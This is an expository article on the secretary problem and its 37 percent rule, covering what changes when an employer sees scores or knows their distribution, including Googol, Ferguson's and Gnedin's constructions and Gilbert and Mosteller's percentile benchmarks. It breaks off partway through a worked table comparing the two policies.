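# The secretary problem's 37 percent rule when an employer has absolute benchmarks and prior experience

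## The secretary problem and the 37 percent rule

The secretary problem, also called the marriage problem or the best-choice problem, is a puzzle in optimal stopping, the branch of probability that deals with choosing when to act. An employer interviews applicants for a single post one at a time, in random order, and must hire or reject each on the spot, with no chance to go back to a rejected applicant. The employer can rank the people interviewed so far against one another but knows nothing about those still waiting, and wants to hire the best person in the whole group. For a large group, the best policy is the 37 percent rule, which is to reject roughly the first 37 percent of applicants and then hire the next one who is better than everyone seen before. An employer who follows it hires the best applicant about 37 percent of the time, whether a hundred people apply or a million.

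Few employers start out knowing so little. Most have filled a similar post before, have test results, or can compare an applicant with employees in the same job. Whether the rule still holds depends on which of its assumptions this knowledge violates.

### The six conditions

Ferguson (1989), in *Who Solved the Secretary Problem?*, gives the standard list. In slightly shortened form it runs:

1. There is one post to fill.
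2. The employer knows the number of applicants, n.
3. The applicants come in random order, every order being equally likely.
4. The employer could rank all the applicants from best to worst without ties, but must base each decision only on the relative ranks of those interviewed so far.
5. Nobody can go back to a rejected applicant.
6. Only the very best will do: the payoff is 1 for hiring the best of the n applicants and 0 for anyone else.

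Condition 4 is strict because a relative rank only compares an applicant with the people interviewed so far. Galvin's lecture notes, *The secretary problem* (2019), give the example of a company that has seen 5 of 20 applicants. It has a complete ranking of the five but doesn't know how they compare with the other fifteen. The first applicant always has relative rank 1, even if they are very weak.

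Condition 6 is also harsh, because hiring the second best of a thousand applicants counts as total failure, no better than hiring the worst. The statistician Dennis Lindley called this goal "nothing but the best". Freeman (1983) repeats the phrase with approval in *The Secretary Problem and Its Extensions* before turning to less strict goals.

An employer can break either of these conditions without breaking the other. One who reads every applicant's test score but still cares only about hiring the top person has more information and the same goal. The goal changes if the employer wants a high score and would be nearly as happy with the runner-up. That case falls outside Ferguson's definition of a secretary problem, in which the payoff depends on the applicants' relative ranks and not on their actual values.

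### Why there is a single cut-off

Suppose the sixth of ten applicants is only second best among the first six. The employer has already rejected someone better, so this applicant cannot be the best of the ten, and hiring them means certain failure. Only an applicant who is the best so far can be worth hiring.

An applicant who is the best so far at interview t is the best of all n exactly when the overall best is among the first t. Since the order is random, the chance of that is t/n. The case for hiring a best-so-far applicant on the spot therefore gets stronger as the search goes on. With 100 applicants, such an applicant has a 10 percent chance of being the best overall at interview 10, compared with 90 percent at interview 90.

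An employer's chance of success from continuing to interview never rises as the interviews proceed. *The Fastidious Bride* (Gusein-Zade, 2024), a lecture for Moscow school pupils about a princess choosing among 1,000 princes, gives the reason. An employer who has just rejected applicant t can also reject applicant t + 1, whoever that is, so the chance of success from continuing after interview t is at least as high as it is after interview t + 1.

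Because one quantity always rises and the other never does, they can cross only once. Before the crossing is the look phase, in which the employer should reject everyone, even an applicant who is the best so far, in order to learn. After the crossing, the employer should hire the first applicant who is better than all the earlier ones. The employer cannot do better with a more elaborate policy, such as being willing to hire at interviews 20 to 30, unwilling at 31 to 40 and willing again afterwards.

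### Where the cut-off falls

Let r be the first interview at which the employer is willing to hire, so that the look phase takes in r − 1 people. The best applicant is equally likely to be at any position j, with chance 1/n each. If j is smaller than r, the employer has rejected the best applicant and the search has failed. If j is r or later, the employer succeeds unless someone between position r and position j − 1 also looked best so far and got the job. Nobody did so precisely when the best of the first j − 1 applicants was in the look phase, and the chance of that is (r − 1)/(j − 1). Adding up over the possible positions gives the success probability:

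P(r) = ((r − 1)/n) × [1/(r − 1) + 1/r + … + 1/(n − 1)]

The bracket is the sum of 1/(j − 1) as j runs from r to n. With no look phase (r = 1), the employer takes the first applicant and succeeds with probability 1/n.

The best r, the number of applicants to reject, can be found by adding 1/(n − 1), 1/(n − 2), 1/(n − 3) and so on until the total exceeds 1. The last denominator added is r. Sánchez Galán (2026), in *Secretary Problem Thresholds and Convergents of 1/e*, derives this test by comparing each length of look phase with the next, and notes that it gives a single best length for every n except 2, where taking the first applicant and taking the second each succeed half the time.

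For ten applicants, the sum 1/9 + 1/8 + 1/7 + 1/6 + 1/5 + 1/4 is 0.996, just under 1. Adding 1/3 raises it to 1.329, so the employer should reject the first three applicants. The probability of success is then 3/10 × 1.329, or 39.9 percent. Repeating the calculation for each interview shows the two quantities crossing.

| Interview (of 10) | Chance of success from hiring an applicant who is best so far | Chance of success from rejecting that applicant and continuing with the best policy |
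|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.100 | 0.399 |
| 2 | 0.200 | 0.399 |
| 3 | 0.300 | 0.399 |
| 4 | 0.400 | 0.398 |
| 5 | 0.500 | 0.373 |
| 6 | 0.600 | 0.327 |
| 7 | 0.700 | 0.265 |
| 8 | 0.800 | 0.189 |
| 9 | 0.900 | 0.100 |
| 10 | 1.000 | 0.000 |

The decision at interview 4 makes very little difference. An employer who rejected four people instead of three would still succeed 39.8 percent of the time.

If x is the share of applicants in the look phase, then as n grows, the bracket in the formula approaches the area under the curve 1/t between x and 1. That area is −log x (the natural logarithm), so the success probability approaches −x log x. This probability is highest where its slope, −log x − 1, is zero, which happens at x = 1/e, where e is about 2.718. The best share to reject is therefore 1/e, or about 36.8 percent. Substituting x = 1/e into −x log x also gives 1/e, so the chance of success is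 about 36.8 percent too.

The approximation is good even for modest numbers. With 100 applicants, the best look phase is 37 people and the success probability is 0.3710, according to Random's *The Secretary Problem*, a chapter of an online probability course. Sánchez Galán proves that for certain values of n, the continued fraction of 1/e, a standard tool for approximating a number, gives the best look phase exactly. It yields the fractions 3/8, 4/11, 7/19 and 32/87, which mean rejecting the first 3 of 8 applicants, the first 4 of 11, and so on.

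### How the rule fails

An employer who follows the best policy still misses the best applicant most of the time, in one of two ways. The employer may hire someone after the look phase who is the best so far while a better applicant is still waiting. Or the employer may have rejected the best applicant during the look phase. Then no later applicant can be the best so far, so the employer interviews everyone and hires the last applicant by default.

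The best applicant is equally likely to be anywhere in the order, so the chance that they fall in the look phase is the look phase's share of the list, (r − 1)/n. The table combines this with the success probabilities from Random, and the remaining probability is the chance of hiring too soon.

| Applicants | Number rejected in the look phase | Hires the best | Hires too soon | Takes the last applicant by default |
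|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1 | 50.0% | 16.7% | 33.3% |
| 5 | 2 | 43.3% | 16.7% | 40.0% |
| 10 | 3 | 39.9% | 30.1% | 30.0% |
| 20 | 7 | 38.4% | 26.6% | 35.0% |
| 50 | 18 | 37.4% | 26.6% | 36.0% |
| 100 | 37 | 37.1% | 25.9% | 37.0% |

In a long search, the employer ends up with the last applicant by default about as often as they hire the best one. The last applicant is in effect a random pick from everyone except the best, so with 100 applicants the employer gets, on average, the 51st best. Hiring too soon does less damage, because the person hired was better than everyone in the look phase. For employers who hire before the last interview, Freeman reports a formula in which the chance of hiring a given applicant falls with each place down the true ranking. Condition 6 treats all failures alike, but these differences matter a good deal to most people who have had to work with the person they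 hired.

### Where the problem came from

The problem circulated by word of mouth before it appeared in print. Merrill Flood recalled presenting a version, the "fiancé problem", at a conference in January 1950, and the statistician Frederick Mosteller heard it from Andrew Gleason in 1955. It reached the public in February 1960, when Martin Gardner's column in *Scientific American* described a game called Googol, in which a player turns over slips of paper and tries to stop at the largest number. Gardner credited the game to John Fox and Gerald Marnie, and a solution by Leo Moser and J. R. Pounder followed in March. Lindley published the first solution in a scientific journal in 1961, working backwards from the last applicant. In 1963 the Russian mathematician Evgeny Dynkin solved it a different way, considering only applicants who are the best so far and asking at each one whether to stop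 or wait for the next. A 1966 paper by John Gilbert and Mosteller introduced most of the variations that later authors studied, including the case where the employer can see applicants' actual scores.

Ferguson's history of the problem also includes a much older, half-serious precedent. After the astronomer Johannes Kepler lost his first wife in 1611, he spent nearly two years considering eleven women and married the fifth. With eleven applicants the formula gives r = 5, so the fifth is the first the rule would allow him to choose. But Kepler hardly met the rule's conditions. He went back to the fourth candidate, who turned him down, and as a widower he was not a beginner. Ferguson finds it unreasonable to assume either that he knew nothing about women or that he knew everything.

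### Scores, percentiles and distributions

Most employers stand where Kepler stood, somewhere between knowing nothing and knowing everything, and it takes a few ideas from probability to say where.

A score measures an applicant on a fixed scale, regardless of who else has applied. A typist's score of 80 words a minute, for example, is the same whether the rivals manage 50 or 95. To judge whether 80 is rare, the employer also needs the distribution of scores, which is how common each score is in the population the applicants come from. The employer can then convert any score into a percentile, the share of that population scoring below it. If 90 percent of typists are slower than 80 words a minute, then 80 is at the 90th percentile, and each applicant still to come has a one in ten chance of being faster.

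That last step also needs the applicants to be independent draws from the distribution, so that one person's score does not affect the next person's. Dice rolls are independent in this way, and Hill (2009), in *Knowing When to Stop*, uses them to explain the case of full information. In Hill's game a player may roll a die up to five times and wins the number showing when they stop. The player already knows that each face has a one in six chance on every roll, so they would learn nothing from a look phase and should keep a 6 on the first roll.

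Suppose the first of ten job applicants scores at the 99th percentile. The chance that none of the other nine does better is 0.99 to the ninth power, or 91 percent. An employer who could see only relative ranks would put that chance at 10 percent and reject the applicant.

An employer with full information knows the distribution of scores exactly, while the 37 percent rule assumes no information. Partial information covers everything in between, such as knowing that scores follow a bell curve but not where its middle lies. In this case the scores may still be independent in the way dice rolls are, but the early ones help the employer work out the distribution. The look phase then serves this purpose as well as setting a bar to beat.

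### What it would mean for the rule to hold up

People who ask whether the 37 percent rule still holds for a better-informed employer may be asking any of three questions, which can have different answers.

Someone who asks whether the rule holds up may be asking about the policy. In this sense, it holds up if the employer, even with the extra knowledge, can do no better than to reject the first n/e applicants and hire the next one who is best so far. This is the most demanding reading, and the one under which a change in the conditions most easily breaks the rule. Scientific American's *This Elegant Math Problem Helps You Find the Best Choice for Hiring* warns readers to check that every condition applies, since altering one can change the best strategy "in ways large and small".

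They may instead be asking whether the best available policy still succeeds about 37 percent of the time. An employer who acquires scores but keeps using the 37 percent rule will do exactly as well as before, because the rule uses only the applicants' order relative to one another, which is still random. But the extra information can make a better policy possible. Samuels (1993), in *Secretary Problems as a Source of Benchmark Bounds*, accordingly treats 1/e, or about 37 percent, as a floor that any employer with more information should be able to match or beat. When the distribution is fully known, the best policy succeeds about 58 percent of the time in a long search, so an employer who keeps using the 37 percent rule gives up more than a third of that success rate.

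Or they may only want to know whether the rule is a tolerable approximation to a best policy that is too complicated to use. Under its own six conditions, the rule still works well when the look phase is somewhat too long or too short. Hill shows this with a crude version that rejects the first half of the applicants. It is sure to succeed whenever the second best applicant is in the first half and the best is in the second, which happens at least a quarter of the time. Other orders also lead to success, and Samuels puts the full chance at about 35 percent, roughly two points below the maximum. Rounding errors make even less difference. Scientific American describes David Wees, a designer of mathematics lessons who expected to view 26 apartments, took 37 percent of that, rounded up and rejected the first ten. The exact answer is nine, and rounding up lowered his chance of success from 38.01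 to 37.96 percent.

How close the look phase needs to be to 37 percent depends, however, on what the employer values. In a long search, look phases of one quarter and one half have exactly the same success probability, 34.7 percent, so they are equally good by the standard of condition 6. But an employer who looks at half the applicants ends up with the last one by default half the time, compared with a quarter of the time for one who looks at a quarter. An employer who cares at all about the quality of the person hired when the search fails would therefore choose the shorter look phase.

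## Scores on a scale the employer does not know

Suppose an employer searches under the usual rules but gives every applicant a new aptitude test, and the first one scores 312. Nobody has taken the test before, so the employer cannot tell whether 312 is a good score. Once a dozen more applicants have scored between 180 and 340, the employer seems to have information that the relative ranks leave out. An applicant who leads by a hundred points looks like a safer choice than one who leads by a single point, although both rank as the best so far.

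### The game of Googol

Googol, the game in Gardner's 1960 column, is another form of the same search. One player writes a different positive number on each of as many slips of paper as they like. The numbers can range from small fractions of 1 to a googol (a 1 followed by a hundred zeros) or more. A second player turns over the shuffled slips one at a time and tries to stop at the largest number. The second player sees the actual numbers, which violates condition 4, and the first player presumably wants to make the task as hard as possible.

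The solution printed the following month ignored both features and gave the 37 percent rule. Ferguson pointed out that this left open whether a player who uses the numbers can guarantee a higher success probability than one who looks only at relative ranks, and whether the player can do so after being told how the opponent picks the numbers. A policy's guarantee is its worst-case result, which in Googol means its result against the numbers that make success least likely.

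The 37 percent rule, with its cut-off set exactly for the number of slips, guarantees a success probability that the opponent cannot reduce, because the rule ignores the numbers themselves. The opponent can only try to make sure that no other policy does better.

If the opponent writes the numbers from 1 to n, a player who knows this can wait for n and always win. If the opponent draws each number independently from one fixed distribution, a player who knows the distribution can win about 58 percent of the time, even in a long game. To hold the player to about 37 percent, the opponent therefore needs numbers that depend on one another.

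### Two slips

With two slips, a player who uses only relative ranks wins half the time, but one who also uses the number on the first slip can always do slightly better.

Before turning over a slip, the player draws a random threshold from a distribution that covers every possible number, such as a bell curve. The player keeps the first slip if its number reaches the threshold and otherwise takes the second. The player always wins when the threshold falls between the two numbers, and wins half the time otherwise. If the threshold has probability c of falling between them, the player wins with probability (1 + c)/2. For example, if the numbers are 40 and 60 and the threshold is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 100, then c is 0.2 and the player wins 60 percent of the time.

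The opponent can make this advantage as small as they like. *Guess the Larger Number* (Gnedin, 2016) solves a version proposed by Hill, in which the opponent may use only whole numbers up to some limit. If the limit is 100, the opponent picks one of the 99 neighbouring pairs (1 and 2, 2 and 3, and so on) at random. A player who turns over 57 knows that the other number is 56 or 58, but the two are equally likely. The player can be certain which number is larger only after turning over a 1 or a 100, and each of these turns up on average once in 198 games. The player can therefore win at most 50.5 percent of the time, and a higher limit brings this figure closer to 50.

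This works as long as any number the player sees has a close to even chance of being the larger of the two. The numbers can be far apart, so neighbouring multiples of a thousand would do just as well, provided there were enough of them to choose from. A higher number is not always more likely to be the larger of its pair. If the opponent uses only pairs such as 3 and 4, 6 and 7, or 9 and 10, a 9 is always the smaller number and a 4 is always the larger.

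### Ferguson's construction

Ferguson found a way for the opponent to do nearly as well with any number of slips. The opponent picks a small positive number α and then takes two steps:

1. Draw a ceiling θ from a Pareto distribution, a distribution with a very long upper tail. The chance that θ exceeds any value x above 1 is 1/x^α.
2. Draw all n scores independently and uniformly between 0 and θ, so that every value below the ceiling is equally likely.

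When α is small, the ceiling could be almost any size. With α at 0.01, half of all ceilings are above 2^100, which is about 1.3 × 10^30, and one in ten is above 10^100.

Suppose the player knows α and the whole procedure, but not the ceiling θ. After j slips, the highest score is m, so the ceiling must be at least m. (Assume that m is above 1, as it nearly always is when α is small.) Before the game, the density of θ was proportional to 1/θ^(α+1). Each score has density 1/θ when the ceiling is θ, so by Bayes's rule the density after j scores is proportional to 1/θ^(α+j+1) for ceilings above m. This is another Pareto distribution, which starts at m instead of 1 and has α + j in place of α.

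If the ceiling is θ, the chance that all the remaining n − j scores fall below m is (m/θ)^(n−j). Averaging this over the possible ceilings gives the chance that m is the highest score of all:

P(m is final) = ∫ (m/θ)^(n−j) × (α + j) m^(α+j) / θ^(α+j+1) dθ = (α + j)/(α + n)

The integral runs from m to infinity, and m cancels out of the answer. With α at 0.01, a player who has turned over 4 of 10 slips should put the chance that the highest so far is the best of the ten at 4.01/10.01, or 40.1 percent. The chance is the same whether that slip's score is 8 or 8 million, and whether it leads by a little or a lot. A player who could see only relative ranks would put it at 40 percent. A higher score is harder to beat under any given ceiling, but it also raises the player's estimate of the ceiling, and the two effects cancel.

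From here the argument for a single cut-off runs as it did for ranks, so the best policy is again a look phase followed by the next score that is the best so far. If r is the first slip at which the player is willing to stop, the success probability is at most:

α/(α + n) + ((α + r − 1)/(α + n)) × [1/(α + r − 1) + 1/(α + r) + … + 1/(α + n − 1)]

The term α/(α + n) favours the player. Scores of 1 or less can carry some useful information, so Ferguson counts a win whenever no score exceeds 1. As α shrinks towards zero, the expression approaches the formula for ranks alone. For ten slips and α at 0.01, its maximum is 39.97 percent, compared with 39.87 percent for the best policy based on ranks.

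Suppose a policy hired the best of ten applicants at least 41 percent of the time, whatever their scores. It would then succeed at least 41 percent of the time when Ferguson's procedure generates the scores, which no policy can do. The same reasoning rules out any guarantee above 39.87 percent, because the opponent can always choose a smaller α. This answers both of Ferguson's questions, since the player in this argument knows exactly how the opponent picks the numbers. Samuels reports that Theodore Hill and Ulrich Krengel later extended the result to searches in which the employer knows only an upper limit on the number of applicants.

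### What Stewart and Samuels had already shown

Ferguson took the idea from Theodor Stewart, who in 1978 studied scores spread uniformly between an unknown floor and an unknown ceiling. Stewart's employer starts with vague information about the two endpoints, equivalent to having seen k earlier scores and knowing the lowest and highest. In this model too, the chance that a new leader is the best of all depends only on how many applicants the employer has seen. After j interviews, it is (k + j + 1)/(k + n + 1), provided the leader also beats the highest earlier score. The best policy again uses only rank, and its success probability tends to 1/e as n grows. In a short search, however, the starting information helps the employer, so this model could not be used to show that ranks give the best guarantee for ten applicants.

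Samuels settled the question for every n in *Minimax Stopping Rules When the Underlying Distribution Is Uniform* (1979; published in a journal in 1981). The argument relies on the fact that adding 50 points to every score, or doubling every score, leaves the search essentially the same. Samuels proves that an employer who wants the best guarantee can therefore consider only policies whose decisions stay the same under such changes. For these policies, the first two scores only set a zero point and a unit of measurement. From the third applicant on, the employer faces the same problem as Stewart's employer, with the first two scores as the known low and high. Stewart had already shown that the best policy for that problem uses only ranks. Samuels then checks the few policies that might hire one of the first two applicants and finds that they also use only ranks.

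When the scores are uniform and both endpoints are unknown, no policy guarantees a better chance of hiring the best candidate than the best rank-based policy does. The same must be true when the scores could have any distribution, because allowing more distributions cannot improve the worst case. In this sense, as Samuels later wrote, knowing that the distribution is uniform is "no information".

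Ferguson credited Samuels with the harder half of the problem. The other half was to find a way of choosing the numbers that would keep every player from doing better than this level, even one who knew the method. That half was still unsolved, so Ferguson answered the title question of the 1989 article *Who Solved the Secretary Problem?* with "Nobody", and then gave the Pareto construction.

### Gnedin's exact solution

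Ferguson's procedure always leaves the player a tiny advantage, which shrinks with α but never reaches zero. Gnedin (1994), in *A Solution to the Game of Googol*, removed it. For every n above 2, Gnedin constructed a way of drawing the scores that makes a rank-based policy exactly the best of all policies, including those that use the scores. Tamaki (2017), in *On Three Topics of the Secretary Problem*, gives the formula. If M is the highest of the n scores and ε is a small positive number, the joint density of the scores is:

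(ε/2n) × M^(−n+ε) when M is below 1, and (ε/2n) × M^(−n−ε) when M is above 1

Since the density depends only on the top score M, the opponent can draw M first, scatter the other n − 1 scores uniformly below it and shuffle all n. Integrating the density over all possible scores gives a total probability of 1 and shows that M is equally likely to be above or below 1. With a small ε, M may have almost any magnitude.

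The same kind of calculation gives the chance that the leader after j interviews is the best of all. Unlike in Ferguson's construction, this chance varies a little with the leader's score, but it always lies between (j − ε)/(n − ε) and (j + ε)/(n + ε). The opponent can choose ε small enough that this variation never changes a decision. At interview 4 of 10, for example, hiring an applicant who is the best so far succeeds with probability 0.400 and continuing succeeds with probability 0.398, so ε must be too small to reverse that order.

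With two applicants there is no such margin, because both choices are equally good, so even slight information in the score can make one choice better. That is why the random threshold works with two slips and Gnedin's result starts at three. Gnedin later found the same pattern in a card game. The opponent writes a different number on each of 52 cards, shuffles them and deals two piles, and the player looks through one pile and guesses whether it contains the highest number. If the piles are unequal, the opponent can choose the numbers so that the player does best by always betting on the larger pile. If each pile has 26 cards, the player can always use the numbers to do slightly better than by guessing blindly.

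Gnedin's construction also shows that no policy can use scores to improve on the 37 percent rule in some searches without doing worse in others. When there are three or more applicants and their scores come from Gnedin's distribution, an employer who lets the scores change a hiring decision has a lower average chance of success, so their policy must do worse than the rule for some sets of scores.

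### When the employer knows the shape of the distribution

Few employers believe that test scores could follow any pattern at all. Ruling some patterns out may raise the guarantee, but whether it does depends heavily on which patterns remain. The table gives the best guarantee in a long search.

| What the employer knows about the scores | Guaranteed success probability |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.368 |
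| Uniform, with both endpoints unknown | 0.368 |
| Uniform, with known width but unknown location | 0.435 |
| Normal, with unknown mean and variance | 0.580 |
| The exact distribution | 0.580 |

*On a Best Choice Problem with Partial Information* (Petruccelli, 1980) works out the case where the employer knows the width of the range of scores but not where it starts. Suppose a test's designer tells the employer only that scores are spread evenly over a band of 100 points. If the lowest score so far is 212 and the highest is 305, the band cannot extend beyond 312, so the leading candidate is within 7 points of the top. If the lowest score were 260 instead, the band could extend to 360, and the leader could be as much as 55 points below the top.

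Petruccelli's policy therefore hires an applicant who is the best so far only if the distance between the lowest and highest scores seen is large enough. The required distance shrinks as the search goes on. With 100 applicants still to come, the scores must span about 98 of the 100 points, and with 50 to come, about 96. Even a terrible applicant is useful to this employer, because a very low score narrows down where the top of the scale can be.

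Tamaki describes an employer who knows the distribution of scores exactly but not the number of applicants, which is equally likely to be anything from 1 to n. In a long search, that employer's best policy also succeeds with probability 0.4352. Not knowing where a scale of fixed width begins therefore lowers the chance of success as much as not knowing how many people will apply.

Normal scores, which follow a bell curve, are much more useful. Two numbers describe the whole curve: its mean and its standard deviation, which measures how widely the scores spread. Every applicant's score, even a low one, helps the employer estimate both. Once the employer knows them, they also know how rare any high score is. According to Petruccelli, as the number of applicants grows, the best guarantee for normal scores tends to the same limit as if the employer had known the distribution from the start. Ferguson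 remarks that when only the mean is unknown, the opponent in a long game might as well reveal it.

When scores are uniform on a scale with unknown endpoints, only the lowest and highest scores so far help the employer estimate the ceiling. The scores between them are spread evenly over that range whatever the true endpoints are, so they add no information. In a longer search the employer can estimate the ceiling more precisely but is no better at judging whether the leader will be beaten. After j applicants, the gap between the highest score and the ceiling averages 1/(j + 1) of the width of the scale. After 37 of 100 applicants, an average of about 1.7 of the remaining 63 will beat the leader by scoring in that gap. After 370,000 of a million, the gap is far narrower, but 630,000 applicants remain, so the average is still about 1.7.

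With normal scores, the estimates improve fast enough only when the search is very long. After 37 of 100 applicants, an employer's estimate of the score at the 99th percentile has a standard error of about 0.32 standard deviations. An error of that size could mean that 0.4 percent or 2.2 percent of people are above the estimated score, instead of 1 percent. This is a serious error when judging whether any of the next 63 applicants will be better. After 370,000 of a million applicants, an error of one standard error would change the share of people above a one-in-a-million score by only about 3 percent of its value. An employer with a hundred applicants should therefore not count on a 58 percent chance of hiring the best one if they have to learn the mean and standard deviation as they go.

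### Why the worst case matters without an opponent

Googol is relevant to hiring, even though nobody sets applicants' scores to frustrate an employer, partly because Ferguson's opponent follows a fixed random procedure and never reacts to the player. The mathematics is the same if that procedure describes the employer's own uncertainty. An employer who had no idea whether the top score would be nearer to ten or ten billion, and who thought scores were spread evenly below it, would gain almost nothing from seeing the scores.

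But hardly any employer is that ignorant. In Ferguson's procedure with α at 0.01, the ceiling has an even chance of being above 10^30. Someone who gives a typing test knows before testing anyone that no applicant will type a thousand words a minute. The objection succeeds here because the proof depends on such ignorance, and an employer who knows more may be able to do better.

However, knowing that a test is marked out of 100 is little help unless the employer also knows something about how marks are distributed, such as what share of people get more than 90. Gnedin points out that squeezing the whole number line into a finite interval keeps the numbers in the same order and so leaves the game unchanged. An opponent who wanted to write x could instead write 100x/(1 + x), which always lies between 0 and 100. Rounding to whole marks does limit the opponent, but it made a difference of only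 half a percentage point in the two-slip game.

Assuming that scores are normal is more useful, and for many tests it may be roughly true. But the assumption matters most at the top of the scale, where the employer has the fewest scores to check it against. A bell curve that fits the middle scores well can still be wrong about the top 1 percent. For instance, if a hard test runs out of difficult questions, the top scores will bunch below the maximum mark instead of thinning out. The guarantee of 0.580 does not apply here, because it is the worst case for normal distributions only.

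Any promise of better odds than the 37 percent rule offers must therefore rest on an assumption about the distribution of scores. If a consultant claims that a scoring system will find the best applicant more often than the rule does "whoever applies", the claim is false for any search with three or more applicants. If the consultant says that past test scores have followed a bell curve, the employer can ask for the data. The worst-case result does not show that employers should ignore scores they have good reason to understand.

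The result also depends on counting only the best applicant as a success. Samuels considers uniform scores with unknown endpoints when the employer instead wants to get as close as possible to the top of the scale on average. Seeing the scores then improves the worst-case guarantee. With 1,000 applicants, the best policy that uses only ranks hires someone about 0.39 percent of the scale's width below the top on average. The best policy that uses scores reduces this to about 0.35 percent, and knowing the endpoints reduces it to 0.20 percent. Seeing the scores therefore provides about a fifth of the improvement, and knowing the endpoints provides the rest.

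## Scores from a known distribution

Suppose employers have used the aptitude test for years, and its publisher supplies a table showing the share of applicants who score below each mark. The employer still cannot go back to a rejected applicant and still wants only the best of the n applicants. But the table now places a score of 312 at, say, the 97th percentile, whatever the earlier applicants scored.

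Gilbert and Mosteller solved this full-information problem in their 1966 paper. Under their policy, the employer hires the first applicant who meets two conditions:

1. The applicant is the best so far.
2. The applicant's percentile reaches a benchmark, which depends only on how many applicants are still to come.

When the employer knows the distribution of applicants' scores and wants the best chance of hiring the top applicant, the employer hires the first applicant who is the best so far and whose score is above a threshold. The threshold falls as fewer applicants remain. The 37 percent rule also requires the applicant to be the best so far, but the threshold replaces its look phase, in which the employer rejects the first 37 percent of applicants. If nobody meets both conditions, the employer takes the last applicant.

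The same benchmarks work for typing speeds, exam marks or sales figures, because converting scores to percentiles keeps the applicants in the same order and success depends only on who is best. In *Learning When to Stop Searching*, a study of how thousands of people played this game, Goldstein, McAfee and colleagues (2019) point out that a player who knows the percentiles needs to know nothing else about the distribution.

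### Deriving the benchmark

Suppose the current applicant is the best so far, at percentile b (written as a decimal), and k applicants are still to come. Hiring this applicant succeeds if all k score lower. Each does so with probability b, so the chance of success is b^k.

The figure b^k still holds after a long search without a hire, because future scores are independent of past ones. Carreira (2018), in *The pre-commitment best-choice problem*, at first argued that Gilbert and Mosteller had made a mistake here. The evidence was that in simulated searches that had gone on for some time, the highest remaining score was higher than expected. The 2026 revision withdraws the claim. The simulations had selected searches in which the best applicant had not yet appeared, which left high scores among the rest.

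The alternative is to reject the current applicant and hire the next one who scores above b. Suppose all the applicants since then have scored below b and m are left. There were k − m of these weaker applicants, so the chance of getting this far is b^(k−m). The best of the remaining m scores above b with probability 1 − b^m, and is equally likely to be in any of the m positions. The chance that the very next applicant is both above b and the best of those left is therefore (1 − b^m)/m. Multiplying the two chances and adding up over every m from 1 to k gives the chance of success from waiting:

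Σ (b^(k−m) − b^k)/m, for m = 1 to k

The benchmark is the percentile at which this sum equals b^k, so that hiring and waiting are equally good. Dividing both sides by b^k gives Gilbert and Mosteller's equation:

(b^−1 − 1)/1 + (b^−2 − 1)/2 + … + (b^−k − 1)/k = 1

The left side falls as b rises, so each k has exactly one benchmark.

With one applicant to come, the equation is 1/b − 1 = 1, so b is 0.5. The employer should hire a best-so-far applicant who is in the top half of the population. With two to come, the equation is quadratic, and its solution is (1 + √6)/5, or 0.690. At that score, hiring now and waiting give the employer the same chance of getting the best applicant. The chance that neither of the two remaining applicants is better is 0.690², or 0.476. Exactly one of them is better with probability 2 × 0.310 × 0.690 = 0.428, and an employer who waits hires that person. Both are better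 with probability 0.096, and in half of those cases the first is the better of the two, which adds 0.048 and brings the chance of success from waiting to 0.476.

The derivation compares hiring now with waiting for the next better applicant, but an employer could also hold out for someone much better. Tamaki (2009), in *Optimal Choice of the Best Available Applicant in the Full-information Models*, explains why this option doesn't change the decision. Anyone who beats an applicant at the benchmark has a higher score and fewer rivals still to come, so if it was right to hire the earlier applicant, it is also right to hire the later one. If the current applicant is below the benchmark, waiting for the next better one is already the better choice, and the option to be more selective can only strengthen the case for waiting.

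### Benchmarks for fifteen applicants

The table lists Goldstein and colleagues' percentile benchmarks for a search with 15 applicants. The last column gives the equivalent scores, rounded to whole numbers, on a test whose scores follow a bell curve with mean 100 and standard deviation 15.

| Interview | Applicants still to come | Benchmark percentile | Benchmark score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 14 | 94.5 | 124 |
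| 2 | 13 | 94.1 | 123 |
| 3 | 12 | 93.6 | 123 |
| 4 | 11 | 93.1 | 122 |
| 5 | 10 | 92.4 | 121 |
| 6 | 9 | 91.6 | 121 |
| 7 | 8 | 90.6 | 120 |
| 8 | 7 | 89.4 | 119 |
| 9 | 6 | 87.8 | 117 |
| 10 | 5 | 85.6 | 116 |
| 11 | 4 | 82.5 | 114 |
| 12 | 3 | 77.6 | 111 |
| 13 | 2 | 69.0 | 107 |
| 14 | 1 | 50.0 | 100 |
| 15 | 0 | none | any |

The rows also apply to shorter searches. The first of seven applicants faces the same benchmark as the ninth of fifteen, 87.8, because six applicants remain in both cases. Longer searches start with a higher benchmark. *Optimal Sequential Decisions with Information Invariance* (Enns, 2004) gives a first benchmark of 99.2 for 100 applicants, a score of about 136 on this test.

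The benchmark falls because a given score is less likely to be beaten as the applicants run out. An applicant who scores 116 has a 12 percent chance of outscoring everyone still to come when 14 applicants are left, and a 46 percent chance when five are left. The employer also has less to gain by waiting, since fewer people are left who might be better.

Gnedin and Miretskiy's *Winning Rate in the Full-Information Best Choice Problem* restates Gilbert and Mosteller's result that k(1 − b), the average number of later applicants who will score above the benchmark, approaches a constant, c = 0.804, as k grows. An employer with many applicants to come should therefore hire an applicant who is the best so far if the expected number of better applicants still to come is no more than about 0.8. The exact figure is 0.77 for the first of 15 applicants and 0.5 when only one applicant is still to come.

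### Why there is no look phase

An employer who knows the distribution would learn nothing from a look phase, as in Hill's dice game. Demers (2018) notes in *The Duration of Optimal Stopping Problems* that the employer can set their standard before the first interview.

Suppose the first of the 15 applicants scores 130, two standard deviations above the mean. The chance that none of the other 14 scores higher is 72 percent, while waiting for someone better has a 26 percent chance of success. The employer should therefore hire this applicant immediately.

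Enns works out a case in which the employer learns the distribution only after seeing the first applicant's score, as might happen if the publisher's table arrived a day late. The employer should reject the first applicant, whatever the score, and then use the usual benchmarks, so the look phase is one person. With 15 applicants, this delay reduces the success probability from 59.9 to 57.6 percent.

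Without a look phase, even the earliest applicants can get the job. In a long search, Gnedin and Miretskiy's formula implies that the employer hires the best applicant 55 percent of the time if that person comes first, about 62 percent if they come halfway through and 45 percent if they come last. Under the 37 percent rule, the best applicant cannot get the job if they come during the look phase. They are almost certain to get it if they come immediately after, but the chance falls to 37 percent if they come last.

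### One search under both policies

The next table shows an invented search with 15 applicants. One employer sees only relative ranks and uses a look phase of five people, the best length for 15 applicants. The other sees the scores and uses the benchmarks.

| Interview | Score | Best so far? | Employer using the 37 percent rule | Benchmark score | Employer using benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
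| 1 | 96 | yes | rejects | 124 | rejects |
| 2 | 108 | yes | rejects | 123 | rejects |
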